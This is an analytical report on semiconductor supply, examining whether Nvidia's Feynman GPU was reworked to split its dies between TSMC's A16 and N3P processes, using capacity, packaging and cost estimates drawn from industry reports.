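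Chiam and colleagues attributed the shortage to a lack of clean rooms, the dust-free halls that hold the equipment. TSMC's investment did not exceed its previous peak until 2025, more than two years after the AI boom began. The company could buy more equipment but had nowhere to put it. They concluded that for the next two years, a customer could get more N3 wafers only if another gave some up. Phone makers were most likely to do so, because expensive memory was pushing up phone prices and weakening sales.

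N3 has more wafer capacity than the N2 family, but its capacity is growing more slowly. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA Reportedly The First & Only Customer For TSMC's Bleeding-Edge A16 Process*, mentioned an estimate of up to 160,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. The newsletter Global Semi Research put capacity at 200,000 and expected another 50,000 in 2027, half from a converted older fab and half from a new phase of an existing one. The new phase would start production in late June 2027 at the earliest and take a year to fill, so some of the added capacity would arrive only in 2028.

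TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its planned size. It made an exception for N3 in April and announced three more fabs, one in Tainan for the first half of 2027, one in Arizona for the second half of 2027, and one in Japan for 2028. In October it added another in Tainan for the first half of 2028 and moved the Arizona fab forward to the third quarter of 2027. It is also converting 5-nanometre equipment to N3 and shifting work between the 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines.

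Feynman would need its N3P wafers from about the end of 2027. By then the first Tainan fab and the Arizona fab should be running, and many phone chips will have moved to N2. But Nvidia would still be making Rubin Ultra, reportedly also on N3P, so each wafer used for Feynman could mean fewer Rubin Ultra chips. N3P capacity should be easier to get in 2028 than it was when the redesign story appeared, but Nvidia could not count on TSMC having any to spare.

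### How could A16 run out with only one customer?

Reports from late 2025 described Nvidia as the only customer for A16. The claim appeared in the Chinese report that TechNode relayed. TrendForce's *NVIDIA May Be TSMC's Only A16 Customer So Far* attributes it to the Korean outlet EBN News, and Mujtaba attributes it to DIGITIMES. The outlets may have drawn on one another. EBN News also reported that Apple had not begun talks with TSMC about A16 for its phone processors.

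Being the only customer for A16 does not give Nvidia sole use of the machines that make it, because much of the work on an A16 wafer is the same as on an N2 wafer. In Tom's Hardware's *TSMC 1.6nm update*, TSMC's Ken Wang says that A16 keeps N2P's front-side structure and most of its layout patterns. A process diagram from TSMC's A16 paper, published by the VLSI Symposium (2026), shows that the additional work, on the back of the wafer, begins only after the front is complete.

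An A16 wafer therefore probably spends about as long as an N2 wafer in the lithography and etching machines that form the transistors, and then needs more equipment to process the back. If the front-side machines are fully booked, Nvidia competes for them with Apple, Qualcomm and AMD, even though none of them uses A16.

A16 and N2 also appear to share production sites. The table in the 3dtested copy lists the first phases of Fab 20 in Hsinchu and Fab 22 in Kaohsiung, and the third phase in Arizona, as sites for both. TrendForce, citing Taiwan's Central News Agency, described the five fabs planned in Kaohsiung as supporting 2-nanometre, A16 and later processes.

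Some evidence does suggest a separate A16 line, however. DQ India describes the third and fourth phases in Kaohsiung as intended for A16 and A14. DIGITIMES, as relayed by Mujtaba, reported that the third phase would begin mass production in 2027 to fit Nvidia's product plans. AnandTech's point that A16 is a distinct technology also supports this, because ordinary N2 production doesn't use the equipment for the back of the wafer.

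A separate line would not protect Nvidia from a shortage and could make one harder to fix. TSMC would have bought the back-side equipment to match Nvidia's earlier forecast. If Nvidia then wanted more, TSMC would have no other A16 customer whose allocation it could reduce. So A16 capacity could run short because other companies fill the shared machines or because TSMC installed too little back-side equipment. TSMC has not said which of these limits it faces, if either.

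### How many wafers might Feynman need?

Nvidia has not published Feynman's die sizes or sales plans, but a calculation with assumed values shows the scale. A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is

N ≈ πr²/S − πd/√(2S),

where r is the wafer's radius, d its diameter and S the area of one die. For a 300 mm wafer and an 800 mm² die, the first term gives the 88 dies calculated earlier. The second subtracts the incomplete dies at the edge, about 24, which leaves roughly 65.

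If 60% of the dies on a wafer work, each wafer yields 39 good dies, enough for 19.5 packages at two compute dies per package. Ten million packages a year would need about 513,000 wafers, or 43,000 a month. The next table varies one or more of these assumptions and compares each result with the lower estimate of N2-family capacity.

| Assumptions | Wafers per month | Share of capacity, end of 2027 | Share of capacity, end of 2028 |
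|---|---|---|---|
| Ten million packages, two 800 mm² dies, 60% yield | 43,000 | 28% | 16% |
| The same with 40% yield | 64,000 | 42% | 25% |
| The same with 80% yield | 32,000 | 21% | 12% |
| Four 800 mm² dies per package, 60% yield | 86,000 | 56% | 33% |
| Four 400 mm² dies per package, 75% yield | 31,000 | 20% | 12% |
| Five million packages, two 800 mm² dies, 60% yield | 21,000 | 14% | 8% |

The number of large dies per package has the biggest effect on how many wafers are needed, and Feynman, according to heise, would stack several GPU dies. Four 400 mm² dies contain as much silicon as two 800 mm² dies, but they waste less of the wafer's edge and each defect ruins less material, so the same ten million packages need over a quarter fewer wafers.

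In the first case TSMC could make enough wafers by the end of 2027, but more than a quarter of the whole N2 family would go to one product in its first year. Apple, AMD, Google and Amazon would have to accept fewer wafers. Capacity is tighter if A16 is confined to a single factory phase. The N3 phase that Global Semi Research describes has a capacity of 25,000 wafers a month, and TechNode's figures for the planned Tainan fabs imply about 33,000 each, so a single phase of either size could not supply 43,000 a month.

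A separate estimate suggests the real need could be much higher. Chiam and colleagues calculated that if TSMC moved a quarter of its 2026 smartphone N3 wafers (about 109,000) to AI, it could make around 700,000 more Rubin GPUs. That is 6.4 GPUs per wafer, compared with 19.5 in the example above. Poor yield alone can't easily explain the difference, because it would mean that only about one die in five worked. The estimate may also include the other N3 chips that go with each GPU, such as its share of the Vera CPU and the networking silicon. At 6.4 GPUs per wafer, ten million GPUs would need 130,000 wafers a month.

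If that explanation is right, it also supports the idea of a split design. Nvidia could keep much of the silicon around a GPU off A16 without changing the compute dies. It is unclear whether Feynman was ever meant to have all of that silicon on A16.

### Packaging was a bottleneck as well

Besides wafers, Nvidia needs packaging capacity to join the dies and memory in each Feynman. In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues thought the shortage of CoWoS packaging was easing. They argued that TSMC had no reason to build more packaging capacity than its supply of wafers could fill. Customers could also take some of the work to outside packaging companies.

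TSMC was more concerned. Wei said in April that advanced packaging was very tight, and in July that it was limiting his customers' growth. He welcomed competitors' packaging technology because TSMC can still sell the wafers that other companies package. Chiam and colleagues may have been too early. Every additional wafer from TSMC's N3 and N2 lines needs packaging, so the bottleneck can move between wafer production and packaging within months. When an analyst asked how TSMC divides its investment, Wei said it buys equipment for whichever stage is holding up production, which had recently included machines for testing chips.

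TSMC plans to increase both CoWoS and SoIC capacity by more than 80% a year through 2027, according to Focus Taiwan. Borecraft expects one converted display factory alone to package over 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026. A move to N3P would not ease the packaging shortage, because a package with dies from two processes still uses these lines.

### What "fully booked" can mean

The March reports said that TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity was fully booked through 2028, but none specified what kind of bookings these were. A booking may be a forecast, in which a customer estimates how many wafers it will need but promises nothing; a reservation, under which the foundry sets capacity aside and the customer agrees to buy a minimum amount; or a prepaid contract, under which the customer pays years in advance. For wafers two years away, much of the total could be forecasts, which customers can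 revise.

Customers also have a reason to order more than they need. Suppose two customers each need 100 wafers, but the foundry can make only 150 and divides them in proportion to orders. If each customer orders 100, each gets 75. If one orders 150 instead, it gets 90 and the other gets 60, which gives the other a reason to order 150 too. Each then gets 75 again, but orders now total 300 wafers, so the shortage appears to be 150 wafers when it is really 50.

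*Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) identifies this "rationing game" as one of four causes of the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more than sales. When supply catches up, customers cancel the orders they never needed, and the supplier may be left with too much capacity. One remedy the paper discusses is to allocate scarce goods according to past sales, which customers can't inflate, instead of current orders.

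Cachon and Lariviere (1999), in *Capacity Choice and Allocation*, found that dividing capacity in proportion to orders invites such exaggeration. Under an equal split, nobody gains by ordering more than they need, because every customer has the same maximum and whatever small customers leave over goes to the rest. But an equal split gives too little to the customers who could profit most from the wafers, and Cachon and Lariviere showed that no rule can both guarantee honest orders and maximise the customers' total profit. They also found that a supplier may build more capacity under a rule that customers can manipulate.

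Both papers model many retailers who face a known rule and can order freely. TSMC has a few very large customers, deals with them every year, and knows a lot about their products. It does not publish a formula for dividing up wafers, and it may not believe a customer that has badly exaggerated its needs before. The incentive to exaggerate is therefore weaker than in the models, but it still exists.

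Wei evidently agrees. He told analysts in July that he believed each customer was telling him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". He explained that chief executives have to be aggressive, so TSMC adds up their requests and then forms its own view. It also checks the data centres' progress so that its chips don't end up in storage. By October it had sent teams to the United States to inspect construction sites and power supplies. According to Park, TSMC's own estimate of demand still exceeded supply after it had considered electricity and customers' finances.

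Inflated orders therefore don't fully explain the shortage, at least for 2026 and 2027. Inspections are less informative about 2028 because many of the data centres that would house Feynman are not yet built. For those, TSMC has to rely much more on what its customers tell it.

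## How would a chip be split between A16 and N3P, and at what cost?

If TSMC can't supply enough A16 wafers, Nvidia can make more chips from the ones it gets by using A16 only for the circuits that need it most. Malik relayed cnYES's claim that the most critical parts would stay on A16, but did not identify them. The physics of the circuits limits which parts those could be, and AMD already sells an accelerator split in a similar way.

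### Which circuits need the newest process

An AI processor receives data from memory stacks and other chips through input/output (I/O) circuits, stores it in on-chip memory called cache, and sends it over an internal network to the arithmetic units, which multiply and add. When designers divide the processor into dies, they consider how much each circuit gains from a newer process and how much data it exchanges with its neighbours.

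The arithmetic units gain most from A16. They consist almost entirely of logic, switch billions of times a second and produce most of the heat. A denser process fits more units on a die, and a more efficient one lets more run at once within the same power limit. They also draw the large, fast-changing currents that back-side power delivery handles best. The caption to TSMC's A16 paper, published by the VLSI Symposium, gives the gain over N2P for an Arm processor core, a kind of circuit that should suit A16.

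On-chip memory gains less. Each bit usually takes six transistors, which designers already pack about as tightly as the process allows. The transistors in a cell must also match closely or the cell may lose its bit, and smaller transistors vary more. TSMC's N3E kept the memory cell the same size as in the 5-nanometre generation. The 2-nanometre family shrinks memory again, and Mujtaba reports in *TSMC's A16 '1.6nm' Node Promises 10% Speed Boost or 20% Power Cut* that A16 increases the density of both memory and logic by 8–10%.

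I/O circuits shrink least because their size depends on things outside the chip. They have to survive static discharge and drive signals through wires millimetres to metres long. Many also contain analogue parts that stop working properly if engineers simply scale them down.

According to TSMC, N2P has 1.2 times the logic density of N3E but only 1.15 times the chip density, which refers to a mixture of circuits. If logic fills half of that mixture, the density gain x for the other half is about 1.10, from 0.5/1.2 + 0.5/x = 1/1.15.

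A stacked processor also has a base die, which carries the other dies and passes power and signals up to them. It suits cache, the internal network and the external memory controllers. Its area must be at least that of the dies on top of it, so a denser process may not make it smaller. Arithmetic units belong on top, next to the cooler, although Tom's Hardware notes that the top die must also get enough power.

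### What a move to N3P would change

Like the earlier comparison, the estimates below use N3E in place of N3P, which slightly overstates the penalty. A 100 mm² block on A16 with a typical mix of circuits would need up to about 127 mm² on N3E. A block of pure logic would need up to 132 mm², and a block of I/O circuits would need not much more than 100 mm².

Power is the bigger problem. At the same speed, a circuit on N3E would draw 1.8 to 2.0 times as much as on A16. If a 2,000-watt package uses 1,500 watts for arithmetic and 500 for everything else, moving the arithmetic to N3E would add roughly 1,300 to 1,400 watts. Moving everything else would add at most about 480, and probably much less, because the power of I/O circuits depends mainly on the wires they drive. Nvidia could keep the power constant and run the arithmetic units more slowly, but it would then lose much of the benefit of a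 new generation, since N2P alone is 18% faster than N3E at equal power.

Even a modest increase matters in a base die, which is the hardest part of the stack to cool. Shilov reported from a TSMC event in Amsterdam that A16 chips are also harder to cool, because their hot spots lie beneath a layer of wires.

Splitting a chip also means using power to move data between dies. *AMD's Instinct MI455X* (Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito, 2026) reports that in AMD's newest accelerator, the cache in each of two base dies delivers up to 27 terabytes per second to the compute dies above it. Together that is 54 terabytes, or 4.32 × 10¹⁴ bits, per second. Moving that data would take about 43 watts at an assumed 0.1 picojoules per bit for stacked dies, or 216 watts at 0.5 picojoules per bit, a plausible value for dies placed side by side. A single large die would also use some energy to move the data, so the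 power added by splitting is less than these figures.

The connections need space too. If each one carries one bit per cycle at 2.4 GHz, the MI455X's peak clock speed, 27 terabytes per second requires 90,000 of them. The number that fits on a given area is proportional to 1/p², where p is the spacing, or pitch:

| Connection | Pitch | Connections per mm² | Area for 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solder bumps | 40 µm | 625 | 144 mm² |
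| Hybrid bonds | 9 µm | 12,300 | 7.3 mm² |
| Hybrid bonds | 6 µm | 27,800 | 3.2 mm² |
| Hybrid bonds | 4.5 µm | 49,400 | 1.8 mm² |

Hybrid bonding joins the copper pads of two dies directly, without solder. According to Williams (2026) in *TSMC SoIC roadmap targets 2029 chip stacking*, TSMC offers a 6 µm pitch today and plans 4.5 µm by 2029. Designers can therefore separate cache from arithmetic by stacking the dies, which would be difficult with solder bumps. I/O is easier to separate. The MI455X's links to other GPUs in the same rack carry 3.6 terabytes per second, a fifteenth of its cache traffic, so the dies that hold them can sit beside the stack.

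### Changing the process or changing the design

A chip can move to a different process without a new architecture. The architecture includes the types and number of arithmetic units, the instructions they carry out and the way data move between them and memory. Engineers describe these in code, most of which doesn't depend on the process. Design software then turns the code into a layout that is specific to the process.

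| Change | What can stay the same | What engineers have to redo |
|---|---|---|
| A separate die moves from A16 to N3P | Architecture and division into dies | That die's layout, power wiring, timing and heat checks, and masks |
| One A16 die becomes two, one of them on N3P | Instructions and arithmetic units | Layout of both dies, the links between them, the package, and tests of how they work together |
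| Nvidia changes the architecture | Perhaps compatibility with existing software | The code and its verification, followed by all the physical work |

Malik's word "tweak" fits the first row and perhaps the second. The "complete rethinking" in Circlo's retelling would fit the third, but the reported split between A16 and N3P does not require a new architecture.

Even the first row involves a lot of work. Engineers need a different library of basic circuits because the transistors differ, and they have to move the power wiring back to the front of the chip. They then have to recheck that every signal arrives on time and that no area overheats or gets too little voltage. Nvidia could probably reuse some I/O circuits from Rubin, which is already on N3P.

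Moving a die from A16 to N2P would be easier than moving it to N3P. TSMC's Ken Wang, quoted by Shilov, called the logic layout migration from N2P to A16 "quite straightforward", though designers still need a new power network, new software for placing and connecting circuits, and different voltage and heat checks. Moving from A16 to N2P would require similar work. But N2P probably needs the same front-side machines as A16, so the move would do little to relieve a shortage of them. That may be why the reported alternative was N3P.

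### AMD's MI400 as a precedent

AMD launched the MI455X, part of its MI400 series, on 23 July 2026. AMD's specification lists both 2-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes and a total of 320 billion transistors. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* explains which dies use which process, and Wccftech does the same for the previous generation, the MI350 series:

| Part | Function | MI350 series | MI455X |
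|---|---|---|---|
| Eight compute dies | Arithmetic | N3P | N2 |
| Two base dies | Cache, internal network, memory controllers | N6 | N3P |
| I/O circuits | Links to CPUs and other GPUs | In the base dies | Separate dies on N3P |

According to Tom's Hardware, four compute dies sit on each base die and are attached to it by hybrid bonding. The I/O dies sit next to the base dies.

AMD says that chiplets let it optimise compute, memory, cache and I/O separately for performance, power and manufacturing. ServeTheHome adds that mixing processes lets AMD weigh performance against cost and wafer availability. It also points out that AMD is exchanging one manufacturing risk for another, because small dies yield better than large ones but a bad bond can ruin several good dies at once.

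AMD moved the base dies from N6 to N3P, which was itself in short supply, so saving scarce wafers can't have been its only aim. The faster network and the controllers for newer memory probably needed a better process than N6. AMD also cut the cache in the base dies from 256 to 192 megabytes. It doesn't publish die sizes, but ServeTheHome infers that the base dies have probably grown less than one would otherwise expect.

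The precedent is good evidence for the sceptical view that Nvidia would have split the Feynman chip regardless of TSMC's capacity. AMD used two processes in the MI350 series before the 2-nanometre shortage, and TSMC was planning mixed stacks well before March 2026. AnandTech's *TSMC's 3D Stacked SoIC Packaging Making Quick Progress* describes a roadmap on which customers could put a full-size A16 die on an N2 die by 2027. Tom's Hardware reports that, in the 2026 version, TSMC already offers N3P dies on N4 and expects to offer N2P on N3P within a year. A16 is missing from that roadmap, but TSMC senior vice president Kevin Zhang said that "A16 will have stacking capability".

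Two details weaken the sceptical reading. A split would be normal for AMD but new for Nvidia, which has not yet stacked GPU dies and makes Rubin's GPU dies on N3P. TSMC's earlier roadmap also showed A16 dies stacked on N2 dies, not N3P ones. If Nvidia first planned Feynman that way, a shortage could have pushed the base dies from N2 to N3P. That change would save no A16 wafers directly, but it would free machines for front-side processing that N2 and A16 appear to share. It would also fit the Economic Daily News version, which was about 2-nanometre capacity in general.

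Showing that Nvidia changed its plans would require evidence of the earlier plan, such as a document that assigned a particular die to A16 or N2 before Nvidia moved it. A finished Feynman with dies on both A16 and N3P would not be enough. Arithmetic dies on N3P would be stronger evidence of a change than a base die on N3P, because Nvidia would have little technical reason to make arithmetic dies on that process.

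### What the wafers cost

Foundries never publish wafer prices, as heise notes, so every figure here is a rumour or an estimate from unnamed sources.

| Process | Reported price per wafer | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| N3 family | About $20,000 | EE Times, relayed by TrendForce in October 2025 |
| N3 family, including N3P | $25,000–27,000 | Supply-chain sources of Investor.com, relayed by TrendForce in October 2025 |
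| N2 | Nearly $27,000 for Apple | Industry sources of Commercial Times, relayed by TrendForce |
| N2 | About $30,000 | Investor.com, and later reports |
| A16 | Above $30,000 for Nvidia | Industry sources of Commercial Times, relayed by TrendForce |
| A16 | $45,000 | Tom's Hardware's list of rumoured prices |

Both N3 prices appear in TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) and may refer to different versions of the process. According to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Raising N3P Prices 20% Ahead of 2nm Era* (2025), N3P costs 20% more than N3E, so an N3E price of $20,000 would put N3P at $24,000, close to the higher range.

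The two A16 prices are harder to reconcile. The lower one, from a Commercial Times story that TrendForce relayed in September 2025, is a minimum. The higher one, from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes*, would make A16 50% more expensive than N2. That is a large premium for a process with the same front side, though the work on the back of the wafer does add cost.

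Prices have risen since. In June 2026, TechNode (2026) relayed a report that TSMC planned to raise 3-nanometre prices by up to 15% in the second half of the year. In August, Dong (董) reported in *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？* that this increase had taken effect for the N3 versions in shortest supply, and that N2, N3 and N5 prices would rise another 5–10% by early 2027. A 15% increase would take N3P from $26,000 to $29,900, close to N2, which Dong put at $30,000 or more. Yet Dong also reported that N2 still cost 10–20% more than N3. Perhaps the full increase applies only to some N3 orders, or the comparison predates the increase.

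Nvidia might also pay a surcharge for additional wafers. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services*, reported that in 2027 customers would pay another 10–15% for AI-chip capacity beyond their original volumes. A $30,000 A16 wafer would cost about $37,500 if TSMC applied the maximum increases.

### The BNP Paribas estimate

The most specific published figure for the cost of A16 is an estimate by the bank BNP Paribas that moving from N3P to A16 adds $300–400 per compute die. *What the Back of a Wafer Tells Us* (Jason, 2026), a February 2026 blog post whose byline credits "AI analysts" alongside its human author, reports the estimate. The bank's note does not seem to be public, so readers can't check its assumptions or whether the blog reproduced it correctly.

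The estimate is plausible. At 39 good dies of about 800 mm² per wafer, as in the earlier capacity calculation, a difference of $300–400 per die is $11,700–15,600 per wafer. If an N3P wafer costs $20,000, an A16 wafer would cost about $32,000–36,000, which fits "above $30,000". If N3P costs $26,000, A16 would have to cost about $38,000–42,000 or have a lower yield. For example, at that N3P price, an A16 price of $31,000 and a yield of 45–50% would make each good A16 die about $290–390 more expensive than an N3P die at 60% yield.

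Jason multiplied $300 by four dies in a package like Rubin Ultra's to get $1,200, and then estimated that Nvidia would have to charge $6,000 more to keep a gross margin of 80%. The four-die count now looks out of date, because Shilov (2026) reported in June, in *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*, that Nvidia had dropped that version. For two dies, the extra cost would be $600–800. The $6,000 estimate also assumes that Nvidia raises the price by $5 for every extra dollar of cost. To keep the same profit in dollars, Nvidia would only have to raise the price by the extra cost.

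### A package made wholly on A16 and a split one

The cost of a good die is the wafer price divided by the number of working dies on the wafer. The example below uses a made-up package with four compute dies of 400 mm² each on two base dies of 800 mm² each. In the split version, only the base dies move to N3P, and they stay the same size because they have to carry the same compute dies. The example's yields draw on an estimate of the production cost of Nvidia's B200 by the research group Epoch AI, which assumed that 40–70% of that chip's roughly 800 mm² dies work, with 60% most likely.

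| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number and size of dies | As above | Invented for the example |
| A16 wafer | $30,000 or $45,000 | Rumours |
| N3P wafer | $26,000 | Middle of a range from unnamed sources |
| Yield of a 400 mm² die on A16 | 75% | Assumed |
| Yield of an 800 mm² die on A16 | 60% | Epoch AI's central value, for an older process |
| Yield of an 800 mm² die on N3P | 70% | Top of Epoch AI's range, assumed for a mature process |

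A wafer has room for about 143 dies of 400 mm² or 65 of 800 mm². At $30,000 per A16 wafer, a good compute die costs about $280 and a good base die $769. On N3P the base die costs $571. The totals for the silicon in one package, without memory or packaging, are:

| Wafer prices | All on A16 | Split | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A16 $30,000, N3P $26,000 | $2,657 | $2,262 | $395 |
| A16 $30,000, N3P $29,900 | $2,657 | $2,433 | $224 |
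| A16 $45,000, N3P $26,000 | $3,986 | $2,821 | $1,165 |

In the second row nearly all of the saving comes from N3P's assumed higher yield. With equal yields it would be about $5.

Nvidia would also have to pay for separate design work and masks for the N3P dies. If these cost $300 million, an assumed figure, they would add $300 per package when spread over one million packages, or $30 over ten million.

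Bonding losses could cancel the saving from splitting the chip. Both versions in the table use stacked dies, so they have the same bonding losses. But suppose an all-A16 design could avoid stacking at the same silicon cost, and the split design needed four extra bonds. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, about 96% of packages survive, and the silicon cost per good package rises by around $93. If each bond succeeds 96% of the time, the cost rises by about $401, which is more than the $395 saving, even before counting any memory lost with a failed package.

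The saving is small compared with the price of the product. Jason puts the average price of a Blackwell GPU at $30,000–35,000, so $395 is a little over 1% of it. The number of A16 wafers matters far more:

| For ten million packages a year | All on A16 | Split |
|---|---|---|
| A16 wafers per month | 73,800 | 31,100 |
| N3P wafers per month | 0 | 36,600 |

The split version needs 58% fewer A16 wafers per package. With a fixed allocation of 31,100 A16 wafers a month, Nvidia could make about 4.2 million all-A16 packages a year or 10 million split ones. When A16 wafers are scarce, that extra output is worth far more than a few hundred dollars per package, so Nvidia might choose the split even if it cost more. But the split would also need 36,600 N3P wafers a month, and N3P capacity was also short.

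None of these results can be converted into a figure for Feynman, because Nvidia has not published the number of dies, their sizes, or their functions. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen 'Feynman' GPUs to be built with TSMC's 1.6 nm A16* reports stacked chiplets, which doesn't settle any of these points. Some dies might not come from TSMC if Intel supplies wafers, as Mujtaba (2026) reported in July in *Intel Foundry Securing Packaging & Wafer Deal With NVIDIA*. The saving also depends as much on Nvidia's original plan as on the final design. In the example, the split saves 58% of the A16 wafers if Nvidia first intended to make the base dies on A16, and none if it had always intended to make them on N3P.

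## Did the redesign happen?

As of early December 2026, there was no known confirmation or denial of the redesign from Nvidia or TSMC. Later reports still link Feynman to A16, but they can't show whether Nvidia changed the design, because a chip split between A16 and N3P would also use A16. News since April gives more detail about Feynman's packaging, its timing and the supply Nvidia has bought in advance.

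### June: a new kind of package

The first substantial item is the view of Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst known for his notes on Asian electronics suppliers. On 11 June he wrote that TSMC would begin mass production using the CoPoS ("Chip on Panel on Substrate") packaging method in the second half of 2028, earlier than previously reported. Zafar (2026) reports in *NVIDIA's Feynman AI Chip Poised to Break the CoWoS Size Barrier* that Kuo expects Nvidia to be among the first customers and thinks Feynman might be the first product.

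CoPoS is meant for packages too large to make cheaply with CoWoS. TSMC prints the wiring of a CoWoS interposer through a stencil, called a reticle, that covers about 858 mm² at a time. Kuo expects CoPoS to improve the economics of packages above 9.5 times that area, or about 8,150 mm². A square package of that size would be about 90 mm on each side. Only five would fit on a round 300 mm wafer, leaving over 40% of it unused, whereas nine would fit on a square panel 300 mm wide. According to Kuo, CoPoS also does without the interposer. TSMC would assemble the chips on a temporary glass carrier and attach them to a substrate with a glass core between layers of insulating film.

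None of this shows which process TSMC will use for the dies. A larger package would make a split design easier, because circuits moved from A16 to N3P take up to about 30% more area, but it would help an all-A16 Feynman with more dies just as much.

If CoPoS and Feynman both arrive in the second half of 2028, Nvidia would depend on a packaging line still in its first months of production. TSMC also plans a much larger version of CoWoS for 2028, which may give Nvidia an alternative.

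### July: the Rosa CPU

In early July Nvidia gave the first technical details of Rosa, the CPU that will accompany Feynman. Mujtaba (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's Next-Gen Rosa CPU To Feature Rigel "Arm v9.2" Cores* that Rosa's cores would have a larger level-2 cache than Vera's without taking up more area. These details come from Nvidia and don't include the manufacturing process.

A supply-chain rumour about the process followed on 9 July. According to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Rosa CPUs Reportedly Utilize TSMC's 2nm or A16* (2026), Commercial Times wrote that industry insiders "speculate" that Rosa will use TSMC's 2-nanometre family and perhaps A16. The Taiwanese site TechNews also presents this as market talk in *台積電 2 奈米再添 AI 大客戶？* (2026), with a question mark in the headline. Mujtaba's article dates Rosa to 2029 in the text and 2028 in a table. The table is probably right, because Nvidia's roadmap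 pairs Rosa with Feynman.

The rumour is technically plausible. Vera uses N3, and a denser process makes it easier to fit a larger cache into the same area, although a better core design could achieve that too. However, the newspaper was partly interested in suppliers. A16 requires extra polishing and a carrier wafer for the work on the back of the chip, and the story describes how Taiwanese makers of these materials would benefit.

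If the rumour is true, it fits poorly with the March report. Rosa belongs to the Feynman platform and its predecessor is already on N3, so if Nvidia were desperate for 2-nanometre capacity, it could have left the CPU on N3P. Instead it would be adding another product that needs that capacity, and on A16 Rosa would compete with Feynman's own GPU for wafers. But Nvidia may simply have found N2 easier to get than A16. The rumour is only slight evidence against a severe shortage, because the insiders were guessing.

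Later in July, Mujtaba also relayed a rumour that Intel would package Feynman and supply some of its wafers.

### August: A16 again, with more stacking

On 14 August DIGITIMES reported that Nvidia was moving engineers and supply-chain resources to Feynman as Vera Rubin entered mass production. Two Chinese technology sites covered the story that day. IThome's version, published on ifeng (凤凰网) as *消息称英伟达下一代 GPU“Feynman”使用台积电A16制程* (2026), cites DIGITIMES. The other, by Kuai Keji (快科技), cites only the "supply chain" but shares much of the same wording, so the two should count as one report, a detailed supply-chain rumour.

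According to both accounts, Feynman is expected to use TSMC's A16 process, more SoIC stacking, custom HBM and co-packaged optics, which put the parts that turn electrical signals into light inside the chip's package. Nvidia had already presented stacked dies, custom memory and optical links in March. The use of A16 is therefore the main design claim that goes beyond Nvidia's own roadmap, and it had been appearing in the press since September 2025.

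Kuai Keji writes that Feynman will "directly" adopt A16. In context this seems to mean that Nvidia will skip ordinary N2, not that every die will use A16, because reporters usually name only a processor's most advanced process. Neither Chinese account mentions N3P, a shortage of A16 or the March story. A reporter who knew of a forced redesign would probably have mentioned it, but the people who summarised the article may have left it out.

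#### How much stacking capacity?

Kuai Keji reports that TSMC had planned SoIC capacity of 10,000–15,000 wafers a month during 2026, rising to 20,000 by the end of the year. TSMC has now reportedly raised its plan to 50,000 a month by the end of 2027, and is hurrying to finish packaging plants in Chiayi and Tainan.

That is faster than TSMC has said in public. In April it said it planned to increase SoIC capacity by more than 80% a year through 2027, which would turn 20,000 wafers into at least 36,000. To reach 50,000, capacity would have to grow 150% in one year. Both figures could be right, since 80% was a minimum, but the higher one comes from unnamed sources.

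The invented package from the cost example gives a sense of scale. It has two base dies of 800 mm², each carrying smaller compute dies. In one form of SoIC, chip-on-wafer, the factory bonds small dies onto base dies that are still part of a wafer. With 65 base dies on a wafer and a yield of 70%, one wafer supplies almost 23 packages. If TSMC counts its capacity in base wafers and bonding causes no losses, the limits are:

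| SoIC wafers per month | Packages per year |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | 5.5 million |
| 36,000 | 9.8 million |
| 50,000 | 13.7 million |

If TSMC could stack only 20,000 wafers a month with SoIC, that would limit a product that sold ten million packages a year, even if TSMC had plenty of A16 capacity. At 50,000 wafers a month, there would be enough for that product and some left for AMD and others. TSMC therefore has good reason to expand SoIC if Nvidia intends to stack Feynman's dies. But it would need that capacity whether the base dies were made on A16, N2 or N3P, so the expansion isn't evidence that Feynman's process changed.

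#### Was Feynman brought forward?

Kuai Keji expects Feynman in the second half of 2028 and says an earlier start of mass production is one reason for the SoIC expansion. It doesn't give the previous date, and Nvidia had only ever said 2028, so the second half of that year isn't clearly earlier than planned. IThome's account on ifeng makes the more modest claim that Nvidia began development ahead of schedule. One claim may be a distorted version of the other.

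The launch date affects how hard it would be to get wafers. A mid-2028 launch would require the first wafers around the end of 2027, when the lower estimate puts N2-family capacity at 153,000 wafers a month. If the launch is half a year later and capacity keeps growing by 70% a year, about 200,000 a month would be available when production starts. The 43,000 wafers a month in the earlier example would then take up 22% of capacity instead of 28%. A launch late in 2028 therefore makes a redesign less necessary, while bringing production forward would make it more necessary.

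A16 should be ready in time for Feynman. Even if volume production slips to 2027, the later of the reported dates, TSMC should have some months of experience with it before starting Feynman's wafers in the first half of 2028. The reported delay to A16 would not by itself force Nvidia to use N3P.

### What Nvidia told investors

Nvidia has held two earnings calls since the August rumour. Nobody mentioned Feynman, A16 or a redesign on the first, held on 26 August, according to the transcript (*Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). Chief financial officer Colette Kress did describe a general shortage. She said customers' forecasts implied growth of 100% in fiscal 2028, but supply would allow only about 70%. For every $100 of revenue in the previous year, Nvidia could thus supply about $170 of the $200 that customers wanted, a shortfall of about 15%.

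A Goldman Sachs analyst asked Huang to rank the causes, and suggested memory, foundry wafers and power for data centres. Huang declined and said that "our entire supply chain is challenged". Kress singled out memory, but mainly because of its price. The call confirms that Nvidia was short of supply, but it doesn't show that wafers, let alone A16 wafers, were the main problem.

Nvidia's silence about Feynman is weak evidence either way. Its fiscal 2028 ends in January 2028, months before Feynman is due, so a change to the chip would not affect the forecasts analysts were asking about. Companies also tend to avoid discussing a future product while selling the current one, and Nvidia had begun shipping Vera Rubin that month.

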